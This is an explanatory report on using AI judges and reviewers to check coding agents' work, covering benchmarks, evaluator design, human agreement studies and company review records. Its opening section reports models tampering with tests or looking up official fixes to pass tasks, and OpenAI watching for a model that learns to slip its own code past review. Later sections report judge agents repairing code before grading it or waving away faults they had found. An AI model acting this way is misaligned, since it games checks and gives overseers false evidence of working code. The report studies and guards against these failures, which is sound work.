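Models could also exploit the tests. On SWE-bench-style tasks, a model could pass by looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. The team added a monitor that searched the record of each attempt for such shortcuts and penalised them in training. The results below are averaged over three benchmarks.

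| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated. The team used the same monitor to train the model and measure the result, so any shortcuts it couldn't detect count as honest passes. They therefore had an agent search for new shortcuts throughout training and added any it found to the monitor.

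The Qwen team also used agents to judge whole projects, and some of them departed from that role by repairing the code before grading it, running the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or arguing that a failing test didn't matter. With clearer instructions, the judge picked the best of up to four projects in 67% of cases, up from 58%, but adding still more rules lowered the share to 60%. When a judge decides whether code gets merged, it is safer to merge the worker's original copy, so that nothing the judge changed while testing can affect the result.

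The team concludes that no fixed judge stays effective as the model it trains improves. Most users never train their worker, but they create a slow, manual version of the same loop when they rewrite its instructions after seeing what the judge rejects. The practical safeguard is to keep some tasks out of this loop and grade them with hidden tests or human reviewers. If the judge's acceptance rate rises but results on those tasks don't improve, the worker has only become better at passing the judge.

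### When several agents share the job

Adding a judge also divides responsibility, so each agent may leave a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

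The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs. The share fell by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, by about 35 for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and by 1 to 5 for the other two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone seems to be a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

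In the transcripts from the sepsis task, teams checked their work less than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, for example, team members tested the complete program less often than a single agent, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across all the models, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in cases caught, but they explained much less of the gap on the news task.

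Srinivasan and colleagues found that review did not reliably close the safety gap. They required a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager to approve each coder's part, and they also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first.

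The study measured a trade-off between safety and cost, not the correctness of code, and it used only Claude models. It also didn't test whether telling a lone worker that a judge will review its code makes it check the code less carefully. But it gives a reason to be wary of splitting a review among judges. If one judge approves Django's ASCII validator and another approves the Unicode one, it's possible that neither has tried a username on the login page. One judge should run the complete program, and its rejection should be enough to stop the change.

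## Judging design and completeness: reports from builders

Maintainers sometimes refuse a change that passes every test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to send all the program's warnings through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. Under the project's criteria, that is enough to block the change.

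A hidden test can't catch this, because it compares the results of running the code, and both versions give the same result. Similarly, the official Django fix corrects the same faulty ending in two validators, but a worker could have defined the pattern once and used it in both, so that nobody could fix one and forget the other. The tests pass either way, and programmers could reasonably disagree about whether the tidier version justifies a larger change. Poor structure causes problems later, when someone has to change the code, and a confusing screen causes them when someone tries to use it.

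Tests are better at catching missing features, including stubs, which are buttons or functions that do nothing. A test for a record button would need to press it and check for recorded sound, because a stub might still light up. But someone has to know a feature was wanted before they can write a test for it, and many requests to coding agents are too short to list every feature.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

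Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, explains how the application-building system that Anthropic described in March 2026 came about. It began as a system for designing web pages. A worker, called the generator, wrote a page. A judge, called the evaluator, opened the page in a browser, explored it and graded it on four criteria:

- Design quality: do the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole?
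- Originality: are there signs of deliberate choices, or only templates and stock parts?
- Craft: are the spacing, contrast and text sizes sound?
- Functionality: can a user find the main actions without guessing?

A model can judge whether a page follows stated principles more consistently than whether it is beautiful. Claude's pages were already competent but bland, so Rajasekaran gave the most weight to design quality and originality, and showed the evaluator examples of graded pages. The generator revised each page, or started again, 5 to 15 times. The grades rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version to the last one, so a loop like this should keep its earlier versions.

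The system for whole applications added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner described the product and its general technical design but left out finer details, because any mistake in them would have carried over into the code. The generator then built one feature at a time.

Before writing any code for a feature, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. This gave the evaluator a list of expected behaviours, which the user's short request lacked. The list for one stage, a game's level editor, had 27 items.

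The evaluator then tried each item in the running application, including the server and the database. It also graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality against set thresholds, and returned any work that failed, with comments.

### A game maker, with and without the evaluator

Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. Claude Opus 4.5 built it once as a single agent and once in the full system.

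The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked reasonable at first, but the game did not respond to any input because the code linking the characters to the game engine was broken. The full system took six hours and cost $200. It planned 16 features and produced a playable game, though the character overlapped with a platform it had landed on and one wall was too high to jump.

The evaluator's comments were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation. For example, the evaluator found that users could not reorder the frames of an animation because the server checked the general address for numbered frames before the special address for reordering. The server therefore tried to read the word "reorder" as a number and returned an error. The evaluator also found that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started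 and stopped dragging.

The sample findings from this run are all about features that didn't work. None is about structure or duplication, so they don't show how well the evaluator judged code quality, which was one of the four grades.

### How the evaluator learned to reject work

At first the evaluator was a poor tester. It found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. It also tended to test only the obvious actions, so it missed subtler bugs.

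Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for cases a person would have judged differently, and changed the prompt to correct those verdicts. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

Shen and colleagues later found the same behavior in judges of Django patches. A judge may therefore need clearer instructions about which faults matter, rather than more skill at finding them. However, Rajasekaran did not count how often the revised evaluator rejected good work. Stricter prompts usually lead to more of these rejections, as in Jin and Chen's experiment.

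Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work, although using a separate evaluator did not remove the leniency by itself. This fits the controlled measurements of self-preference and is a practical reason to separate the roles even when both agents use the same model.

### The music workstation

Rajasekaran simplified the system when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The generator no longer worked one feature at a time, and the evaluator checked the application only after a complete build. The new test was a one-sentence request for a full music workstation, a browser-based program for composing, recording and mixing songs. The run took just under four hours and cost $124.70.

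| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First check | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second check | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Third check | 10 min | $4.06 |

After the first build, the evaluator praised the design but reported that several central features were displayed but not usable. Users could not drag sound clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After the second build, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording from the microphone, and that users still could not split clips or resize them by dragging their edges. A judge reading the code might also have caught these gaps, but they are easy to notice by trying to record a song.

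The finished program could arrange and mix a short song, and its built-in agent could compose one from written instructions. The program was far from professional quality. The evaluator was little help with the music itself because Claude can't hear.

The three checks cost $10.39, or about 8% of the total. The two rebuilds to address the judge's comments cost $42.77. Together, the checks and rebuilds added about 74% to the cost of planning and the first build, and the rebuilds made up four-fifths of that increase. A team that budgets only for the checks will badly underestimate the cost of using a judge, and a cheaper judge would save little.

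### When the evaluator stopped being worth its cost

With Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant problems throughout each build. With Opus 4.6, the generator could do more of the work reliably on its own, and Rajasekaran found the evaluator unnecessary overhead on those parts. The evaluator still helped with the parts at the limit of the generator's ability.

This agrees with the arithmetic of review, but it is hard to apply because a team must first know which tasks its worker does reliably. Rajasekaran gives neither error rates nor a list of such tasks. One way to find out is to keep the judge running for a while after a model upgrade and count how many of its objections lead to real repairs.

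### What one builder's report can establish

The report shows that this kind of evaluator can find missing features in a large application and that a worker can then add at least some of them. It also gives real costs. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

Rajasekaran compared one run of the full system with one run of a single agent on the game maker, knowing which was which. The full system had a planner as well as an evaluator. Its run cost $200, which would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, and one of those might have produced a working game. A single agent told to play the game before finishing might also have noticed that the controls did nothing. Rajasekaran reports no test of either alternative.

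Some of the improvement in web pages came from the criteria themselves rather than from judging. Both agents had the four criteria in their prompts, and the first version of a page, before any feedback, was already noticeably better than one made without them. A team can get that benefit with almost no extra work by giving the worker the criteria. The criteria can also have unintended effects, as when a phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" made the pages look more alike. This is related to the problem of workers learning to please a judge, but milder.

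Rajasekaran later removed parts of the system one at a time and concluded that the planner and the evaluator were both still useful. This is better evidence than the first comparison, but the report gives no measurements for it. Rajasekaran also works for the company that sells the model. The evaluator's prompt was tuned to Rajasekaran's judgement, so it is not surprising that the evaluator's output agreed with it.

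### Checking a list of requirements

Other researchers have measured how often judges agree with several people. In an early example, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), three coding agents attempted 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in all. Three experts decided which requirements each agent had met, then debated their differences until they agreed. Before the debate, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements.

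The researchers compared this consensus with the verdicts of an ordinary model judge and of a judge agent that could map the project, find the relevant files and read them. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the consensus when neither had a record of the worker's steps.

| | MetaGPT's work | GPT-Pilot's work | OpenHands' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model judge | 84% | 65% | 60% |
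| Judge agent | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Single expert, on average | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The judge agent did about as well as a single expert. The ordinary judge's 84% on MetaGPT's work is weak evidence that it judges well, because MetaGPT met so few requirements that a judge could score well by rejecting nearly everything.

Most of the judge's improvement came from access to the right files. On OpenHands' work, agreement rose from 65% when the judge could only answer questions to 82% when it could also map the project and read files, and to 90% when it could locate the relevant files. Giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse, because one mistake led to others.

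The judge agent cost $30.58 and took two hours. The experts took 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues priced at $1,297.50, assuming a wage of only $15 an hour. These results are old and come from judging weak coding agents, which used GPT-4o and fully completed at most one task each. A missing file is much easier to notice than a subtle fault in a strong agent's code. The tasks also listed 125 softer preferences, but the agreement figures cover only the requirements, so the figures are evidence about completeness, not design.

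Newer studies also find that model judges agree well with people on definite questions. *ProjDevBench* (2026) had a model and several people check whether whole projects broke explicit rules. The model matched the majority of the people 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used a judge to decide whether a later change to a project repaired an earlier one. The judge's kappa with people was 0.78, about the same as the people's kappa with each other (0.77).

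### Do people agree about good code?

Readability and design are harder to study because there may be no agreed answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that few studies of model-written code include human reviewers.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings. In one, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The other two sets were ratings of code summaries and of commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes. Six people rated each commit message from 0 to 4, and on nearly half of the messages their ratings were at least two points apart.

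Researchers usually combine the ratings into a median and measure how well the judge agrees with it. They then compare that with how well people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because a median smooths out individual quirks, while one person's ratings do not. He and colleagues therefore took each person out of the panel in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others:

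$$\text{matched gap} = \alpha(\text{one person, median of the others}) - \alpha(\text{judge, median of the panel})$$

A positive gap means the judge agrees with the panel less well than a person does. The gap was positive overall on all three sets for the best judge from each original study. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges, and neither did two systems that combine several agents.

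Judges sometimes seemed to beat people on the items that people disagreed about most. Part of that advantage comes from how researchers select those items. If they pick summaries because the raters disagreed, those raters will necessarily show low agreement, but the selection doesn't lower the scores of anyone whose ratings weren't used to make it. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place on the disputed code summaries, that person also seemed to do better than the panel.

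*ProjDevBench* reports a strong correlation between model and human scores for qualities such as readability and organisation. The two results may be compatible, because whole projects can differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than short pieces of Java, and because the benchmark averaged the human scores before comparing them with the model's.

### What judges value that developers don't

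In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had thirteen judge models predict which of two models' suggestions a developer had picked. The developers had made these choices during their own work.

| Kind of work | Best judge | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code as the developer types | 68% | 83% |
| Editing code on request | 56% | 67% |
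| Answering programming questions in a chat | 67% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50%. The judges' figures overstate their accuracy because they leave out every pair for which a judge changed its choice when the two suggestions swapped places, which happened often. The figures for people are the share of cases in which a majority of annotators agreed with the developer, and they come from only 30 examples for each kind of work. Even so, people evidently can't predict each other's choices about edits very well.

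When judging code completions, the judges tended to give too much weight to whether the code would work and too little to whether it was clear. In chat, they preferred longer explanations than developers did. For one edit, the developer chose the version with more comments and less protection against unusual inputs, and the judge chose the other. A judge that favors extra protection could push a worker towards the needless layers of code that Anthropic's guide warns about.

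Mittal and colleagues studied small suggestions, and the newest judge they tested was GPT-5. Developers may also choose code that they would later regret, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't always wrong. But a judge that can block changes for being hard to read will often reject code that a competent colleague would accept. That is a good reason to raise style issues only in comments, as Shen and colleagues did.

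### Grading by what a maintainer would merge

If opinions differ, one option is to ask the project's maintainers. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did this for its benchmark FrontierCode, the source of the `LOG_WARNING()` example. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They decided which faults would stop them from merging a change and which would only count against it. A solution with any fault that would prevent merging scores zero.

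Ordinary tests check behaviour, and fixed limits on files and changed lines catch edits that go beyond the task. The coding agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. A model then reviews the changes against written criteria, judging only what the other checks can't settle, such as readability and design. Before using the criteria, their author tests them on a deliberately bad solution, which should score poorly, and on a valid solution that differs from the official one, which should pass.

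Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more criteria that can block a change. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, meaning requirements that the worker should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a neighbouring one. The Django worker went wrong in this kind of case.

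| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Models that were close together on the old version are far apart on the new one. The tasks changed in several ways at once, so thoroughness may explain only part of this. In September, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presented Cognition's own model, SWE-2, as almost equal to Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1. A company that grades its own product has a conflict of interest, although the new version made SWE-2 look much worse.

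FrontierCode measures coding agents, not the model that grades them, and its developer, Cognition, doesn't report how often that model's quality grades match a maintainer's. Cognition reports 81% fewer misclassified solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI found widespread faults in that benchmark, so the improvement is weak evidence that FrontierCode's grades are accurate. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't check the grades.

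The standard is stricter than the maintainers' usual practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, in some cases because reviewers found faults in the merged code. Merged changes may also need fixing later. Barnett followed 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. A team that wants a judge to apply its standards should therefore write down what it would reject, and not just train or prompt the judge to imitate its past decisions.

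## Judges in everyday use: company records and surveys

A company that runs a judge on its own code usually can't count the judge's mistakes the way an experimenter with hidden tests can, because nobody knows which changes are correct. It can count how often the judge comments, how often programmers act on the comments, and how many merged changes someone later has to undo. These records come from real work and cover far more code than any experiment. But they measure how people react to the judge and which faults people notice, so they can look good even when the judge misses many faults.

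### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's reviewer, which is part of its coding agent Codex, writes comments for human programmers. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

$$\text{value} = pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ is the damage the fault does if nobody catches it, $V$ is the effort needed to check the comment, and $F$ is the damage a wrong comment does.

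Suppose a fault would take up 60 minutes of a programmer's time later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves an average of 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 34 minutes. A comment with a 20% chance wastes an average of 14 minutes. The break-even chance is 37.5%.

The break-even point depends on the stakes. If the fault would waste 1,000 minutes, the comment is worth making even if there is only a 3% chance that the fault is real. A typo in someone's personal research notebook may not be worth mentioning even when the reviewer is certain of it. The break-even point also falls if another agent checks the comment first. In the example, removing the human checking time lowers it from 37.5% to 25%.

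OpenAI's default favours few false alarms over full coverage, because a tool gives no protection if programmers bypass it. Teams can use written instructions to set the balance anywhere from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting everything. The formula has no term for faults the reviewer never notices, so using it can improve the comments without showing how many faults they miss.

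Estimating whether a comment is correct is also harder than the formula suggests. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade comments, and they struggled with code they didn't maintain. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that even on familiar code, some comments looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation.

### Codex reviewing Codex

The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes.

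The worker and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so OpenAI watches these figures for signs that the model has become worse at catching its own faults or has learned to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on code written by Codex and code written by people. The seven-point difference may arise, for example, because the comments on Codex's code are wrong more often or because people care less about polishing code they didn't write.

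Neither percentage can capture faults that the model misses both when writing the code and when reviewing it, because those faults produce no comment for anyone to act on. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. That would be better evidence, but they give no number.

They ran a more controlled experiment to find out how much reasoning a reviewer needs. They collected faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with different limits on its reasoning. The reviewer still found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens that a worker spends writing the code. A bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. Their explanation is that refuting a change takes less searching than writing a correct one.

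As the judge's reasoning budget shrank, however, recall (the share of known faults found) fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. A team that saves money by limiting the judge's reasoning would therefore lose the most recall on code written by agents. This is consistent with the coding agent having already removed the faults that a quick check can find.

The test may also overstate how well small budgets perform, because it contains only faults that someone had already found. A reviewer that used a large budget to find a new fault got no credit for it.

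### How Anthropic moved from comments to approvals

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a reviewer made up of several agents. They look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, more than a hundred times what Shen and colleagues paid for a high-effort Opus review of a Django patch.

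The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using this system. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. It once caught a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it.

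Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That rate would be an underestimate if engineers tend to ignore bad comments without marking them.

At that stage a person still had to approve every change. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said the team had begun to relax this requirement over more than six months. When the reviewer seemed to catch every issue in certain files, the team stopped requiring a person to review those files. Code owners still read changes to the most critical parts. If a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set, and later versions of the reviewer must do at least as well on that set.

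By October, Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes what a change now goes through:

- Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and another agent reviews the diff in a fresh session.
- On the pull request, automated tests run again. Agents look for bugs and vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
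- A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from nobody, one person or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person.
- After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version first. The team can switch a feature off or undo the change.

From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is a good sign, because a failing review process would probably have pushed the share up. The total number of reverts may still have risen, since doubling the changes and cutting the share by 40% would result in 20% more reverts.

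The revert rate also misses faults that the team repairs with another change or handles by switching the feature off. Wang says the team watches the incident rate as well. Even if both rates fell, the judges might not be the reason, since the workers, the tests and the release process may all have improved over the summer.

A separate internal test at Anthropic did compare work with and without a judge. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 points when agents produced structured files, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The test did not cover code review, and "up to" leaves the typical gain unclear.

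Osmani also recommends checks that don't depend on a model's opinion. In a property test, a programmer states a rule that must always hold, and a library generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. For the Django bug, the rule could be that neither validator accepts a username containing a line break. This test could catch the forgotten validator even if the worker and every judge had missed it, but someone would have to think of applying the rule to both validators.

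InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change. In March, Anthropic had presented finding a bug in existing code as a strength, after its reviewer noticed one in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, that was wiping encryption keys from a cache. Evidently, examining existing code can also keep a review from ending. The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

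Business customers had been able to try the multi-agent reviewer since March, and by November Anthropic had added further tools. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a `/ship` command that opens a pull request, reviews it and fixes the findings that Claude considers valid. The review's effort settings, which run from low to max, affect both how hard the model works and which findings the user sees. Low effort shows only the most certain findings, and higher settings add less certain ones. A team that raises the setting should therefore expect more false alarms as well as more real faults.

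### A second model after Claude

All the reviewers in Anthropic's account are Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), an engineer who blogs as paddo objects that votes by copies of one model aren't independent, and offers a work log as evidence. In paddo's workflow, Claude reviews each change, then Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews the same diff, and Claude checks the second model's findings against the code.

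Between 20 September and 27 October, 51 of these second reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out. Another let users read each other's files by putting encoded slashes in a file path. Claude rejected about a quarter of the second models' findings as wrong.

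Serious bugs turned up in 29 of the 51 reviews, but several reviews could cover the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Each round of review on that pull request turned up more refund bugs, and paddo suspects that some of them came from earlier repairs. The log doesn't give the number of different changes behind the 51 reviews, so we can't tell from it how often a change that Claude has passed contains a serious bug.

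There are other reasons to treat the count as rough. Claude reviewed at medium effort, some code changed between the two reviews, and paddo only spot-checked the figures that a small model extracted from the reports. Claude also decided which findings were real, so a blind spot that made it miss a bug might also make it dismiss a correct finding about that bug.

The log also doesn't include a second review by a fresh Claude session. That comparison would settle the argument, because any second review may find something. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a second fresh Opus review found some that the first had missed, though GPT-5.4 found more.

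A small benchmark that paddo built from past changes to a private project gives the objection better support. Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four of its runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction for users in all four runs at effort settings from medium to maximum, a mistake Sonnet never made in 80 runs. The models made these mistakes while writing code rather than judging it, but the results show that a model can repeat an error across runs and at higher effort settings. On another change, every model from every company failed.

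The log is good evidence that Claude's reviews had missed serious bugs that other models could find. Measuring how much of the benefit comes from changing models would require both Claude and a different model to review a random sample of the changes again.

### Judges inside a coding agent

Some judges check patches before anyone sees a pull request. The critic in Google's Jules, for example, reads the finished patch and its description in a single pass. According to Korevec and colleagues, it is meant to catch problems such as a patch that passes all its tests but fails on other inputs, or one that silently drops a required field.

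Reading the description can mislead a judge, as in the Selenium example, where every model approved code that didn't do what its description said. When the critic launched in August 2025, it couldn't use tools to check a description, although Google planned to add them. Google published no figures on how many faults the critic catches or how often it objects to correct code.

The judge in Claude Code's `/goal` command has a much narrower job. It is a small, fast model that decides from the conversation alone whether the user's condition holds, and it can also decide that the condition can never hold. If the work isn't finished, the worker gets the judge's reason as guidance for the next turn. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that using a separate model keeps the worker from stopping early because it thinks its own work is good enough.

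Anthropic says these checks typically cost a negligible amount compared with the worker. A small model is a sensible choice because it only has to recognise, for example, that the transcript contains a passing test run, rather than find faults in the code. Most of the difficult judgement goes into writing the condition. The documentation recommends that the condition include a measurable result, a stated way to prove it, and any limits on how the worker may get there, such as leaving other test files alone.

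For the Django bug, "the username bug is fixed" would be a poor condition, since the worker would report that it had fixed the bug. A better condition would require the worker to show that both validators reject a name ending in a line break. The small model could then detect that the second result was missing, but the user would have to know about the second validator beforehand to write that condition. When a script can check the condition, Claude Code lets users run that script after every turn instead of using a model.

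### How often agents review their own code

In November 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and has an interest in making self-review look common and risky.

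In the same survey, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% of respondents must have both human review and self-review by the agent, so the 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of all code goes out with only a self-review. The 47% also covers very different arrangements, because an agent may review its code in the same session, in a fresh one, or while running on a different model.

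Human review may be less thorough than the 82% figure suggests, so teams can't always rely on it to catch faults that a judge misses. In the survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

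In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) used public GitHub records to identify 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026. An AI reviewer had commented on or reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%). In 84% of those, the same product had both written and reviewed the change.

The share varied widely between products. Among AI-reviewed pull requests, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own, while Claude Code reviewed only 0.5% of its own. Claude may judge Claude's work more often than this figure suggests, because the records leave out reviews that happen inside a user's session before the pull request exists. The records also identify products rather than models. Copilot can run models from several companies, so when it reviews its own pull request, the model reviewing the code may not be the one that wrote it.

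Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed many changes left about 60% more comments, on average, on their own changes than on others'. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own and 1.49 on the rest. A few heavily commented changes produced most of the difference, and the two groups of changes differed in size, language and project, so the gap may not mean that judges are harsher on their own work. Controlled experiments found that they are more lenient on it.

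### What developers do with the comments

Several studies have followed what happens after an agent comments on a pull request. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments in 341 open-source Python projects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) matched 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit with developers' responses. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. The studies defined success differently, which is why their results appear contradictory.

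| Reviewer | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, public projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% |
| Codex, inside OpenAI | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| CodeRabbit | The developer accepted the review | 36.4% |
| Various agents, 300 projects | The suggested code went into the project | 16.6% |

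A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, or fix a fault without using the agent's suggested code. The reviewers in the top and bottom rows could therefore be equally good. Developers rejected 56.3% of CodeRabbit's reviews and discussed the other 7.3%. In the study of 300 projects, they adopted human reviewers' suggestions significantly more often than agents' suggestions.

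Codex and Copilot also made different kinds of comments. Of Codex's resolved comments, 88.6% were about code that didn't work as it should, compared with 18.1% of Copilot's. Copilot wrote much more about documentation and alternative approaches. A developer can often settle a remark about documentation in seconds, so Copilot's higher resolution rate doesn't show that it is better at finding bugs.

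Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions that developers had answered but not marked as resolved. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the code was intentional. In one, the agent had reported that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that the delay was intended. Another 67 comments were wrong. In 12, the agent had overlooked an existing fix, such as a check four lines above the code it flagged.

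But developers had accepted the agent's point in 114 of the 470. Counting every unresolved comment as a false alarm would therefore overstate the reviewer's errors. For most of the 15,652 unresolved comments, there is no way to tell whether developers agreed, because only 1,056 received any reply.

The strongest predictor of whether developers acted on a comment was whether it included code they could apply directly. They acted less often on long, complex comments. The acceptance rate therefore partly measures how easy comments are to act on. If a company tuned its reviewer to raise that rate, it could get short comments on small matters and fewer warnings about faults that take a long time to understand.

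### Accepted comments and uncounted faults

An accepted review comment doesn't prove that the code was faulty, especially when an agent accepted it. In Wynter's experiment, agents usually edited sound code after Copilot commented on it. A company's records would show those edits as successful reviews. People also accept harmless suggestions to finish a review sooner. A better record would include whether the comment came with an input that made the code fail before the edit but not after.

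The bigger gap in company records is that they don't show how many of the changes without comments were faulty. Suppose a judge comments on 10 of 100 changes, all ten comments are right, and the authors fix the faults. The record would show perfect acceptance and no false alarms whether 12 of the changes were faulty, in which case the judge caught most of them, or 40 were, in which case it missed three-quarters.

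Some missed faults show up later, but only 22% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisations track defects that reach production. A larger share, 30%, said their organisations track how many tokens their AI tools use. Another 24% said their organisations keep no code-review figures.

Anthropic tests its reviewer on changes that caused incidents, which goes further than most, and paddo admits to having nothing like it. But the test set contains only faults that somebody eventually noticed. It won't include a security hole that nobody has exploited, or duplicated code that nobody has had to change. Once people stop reading certain files because the judge seems to catch everything in them, they also stop finding the faults it misses.

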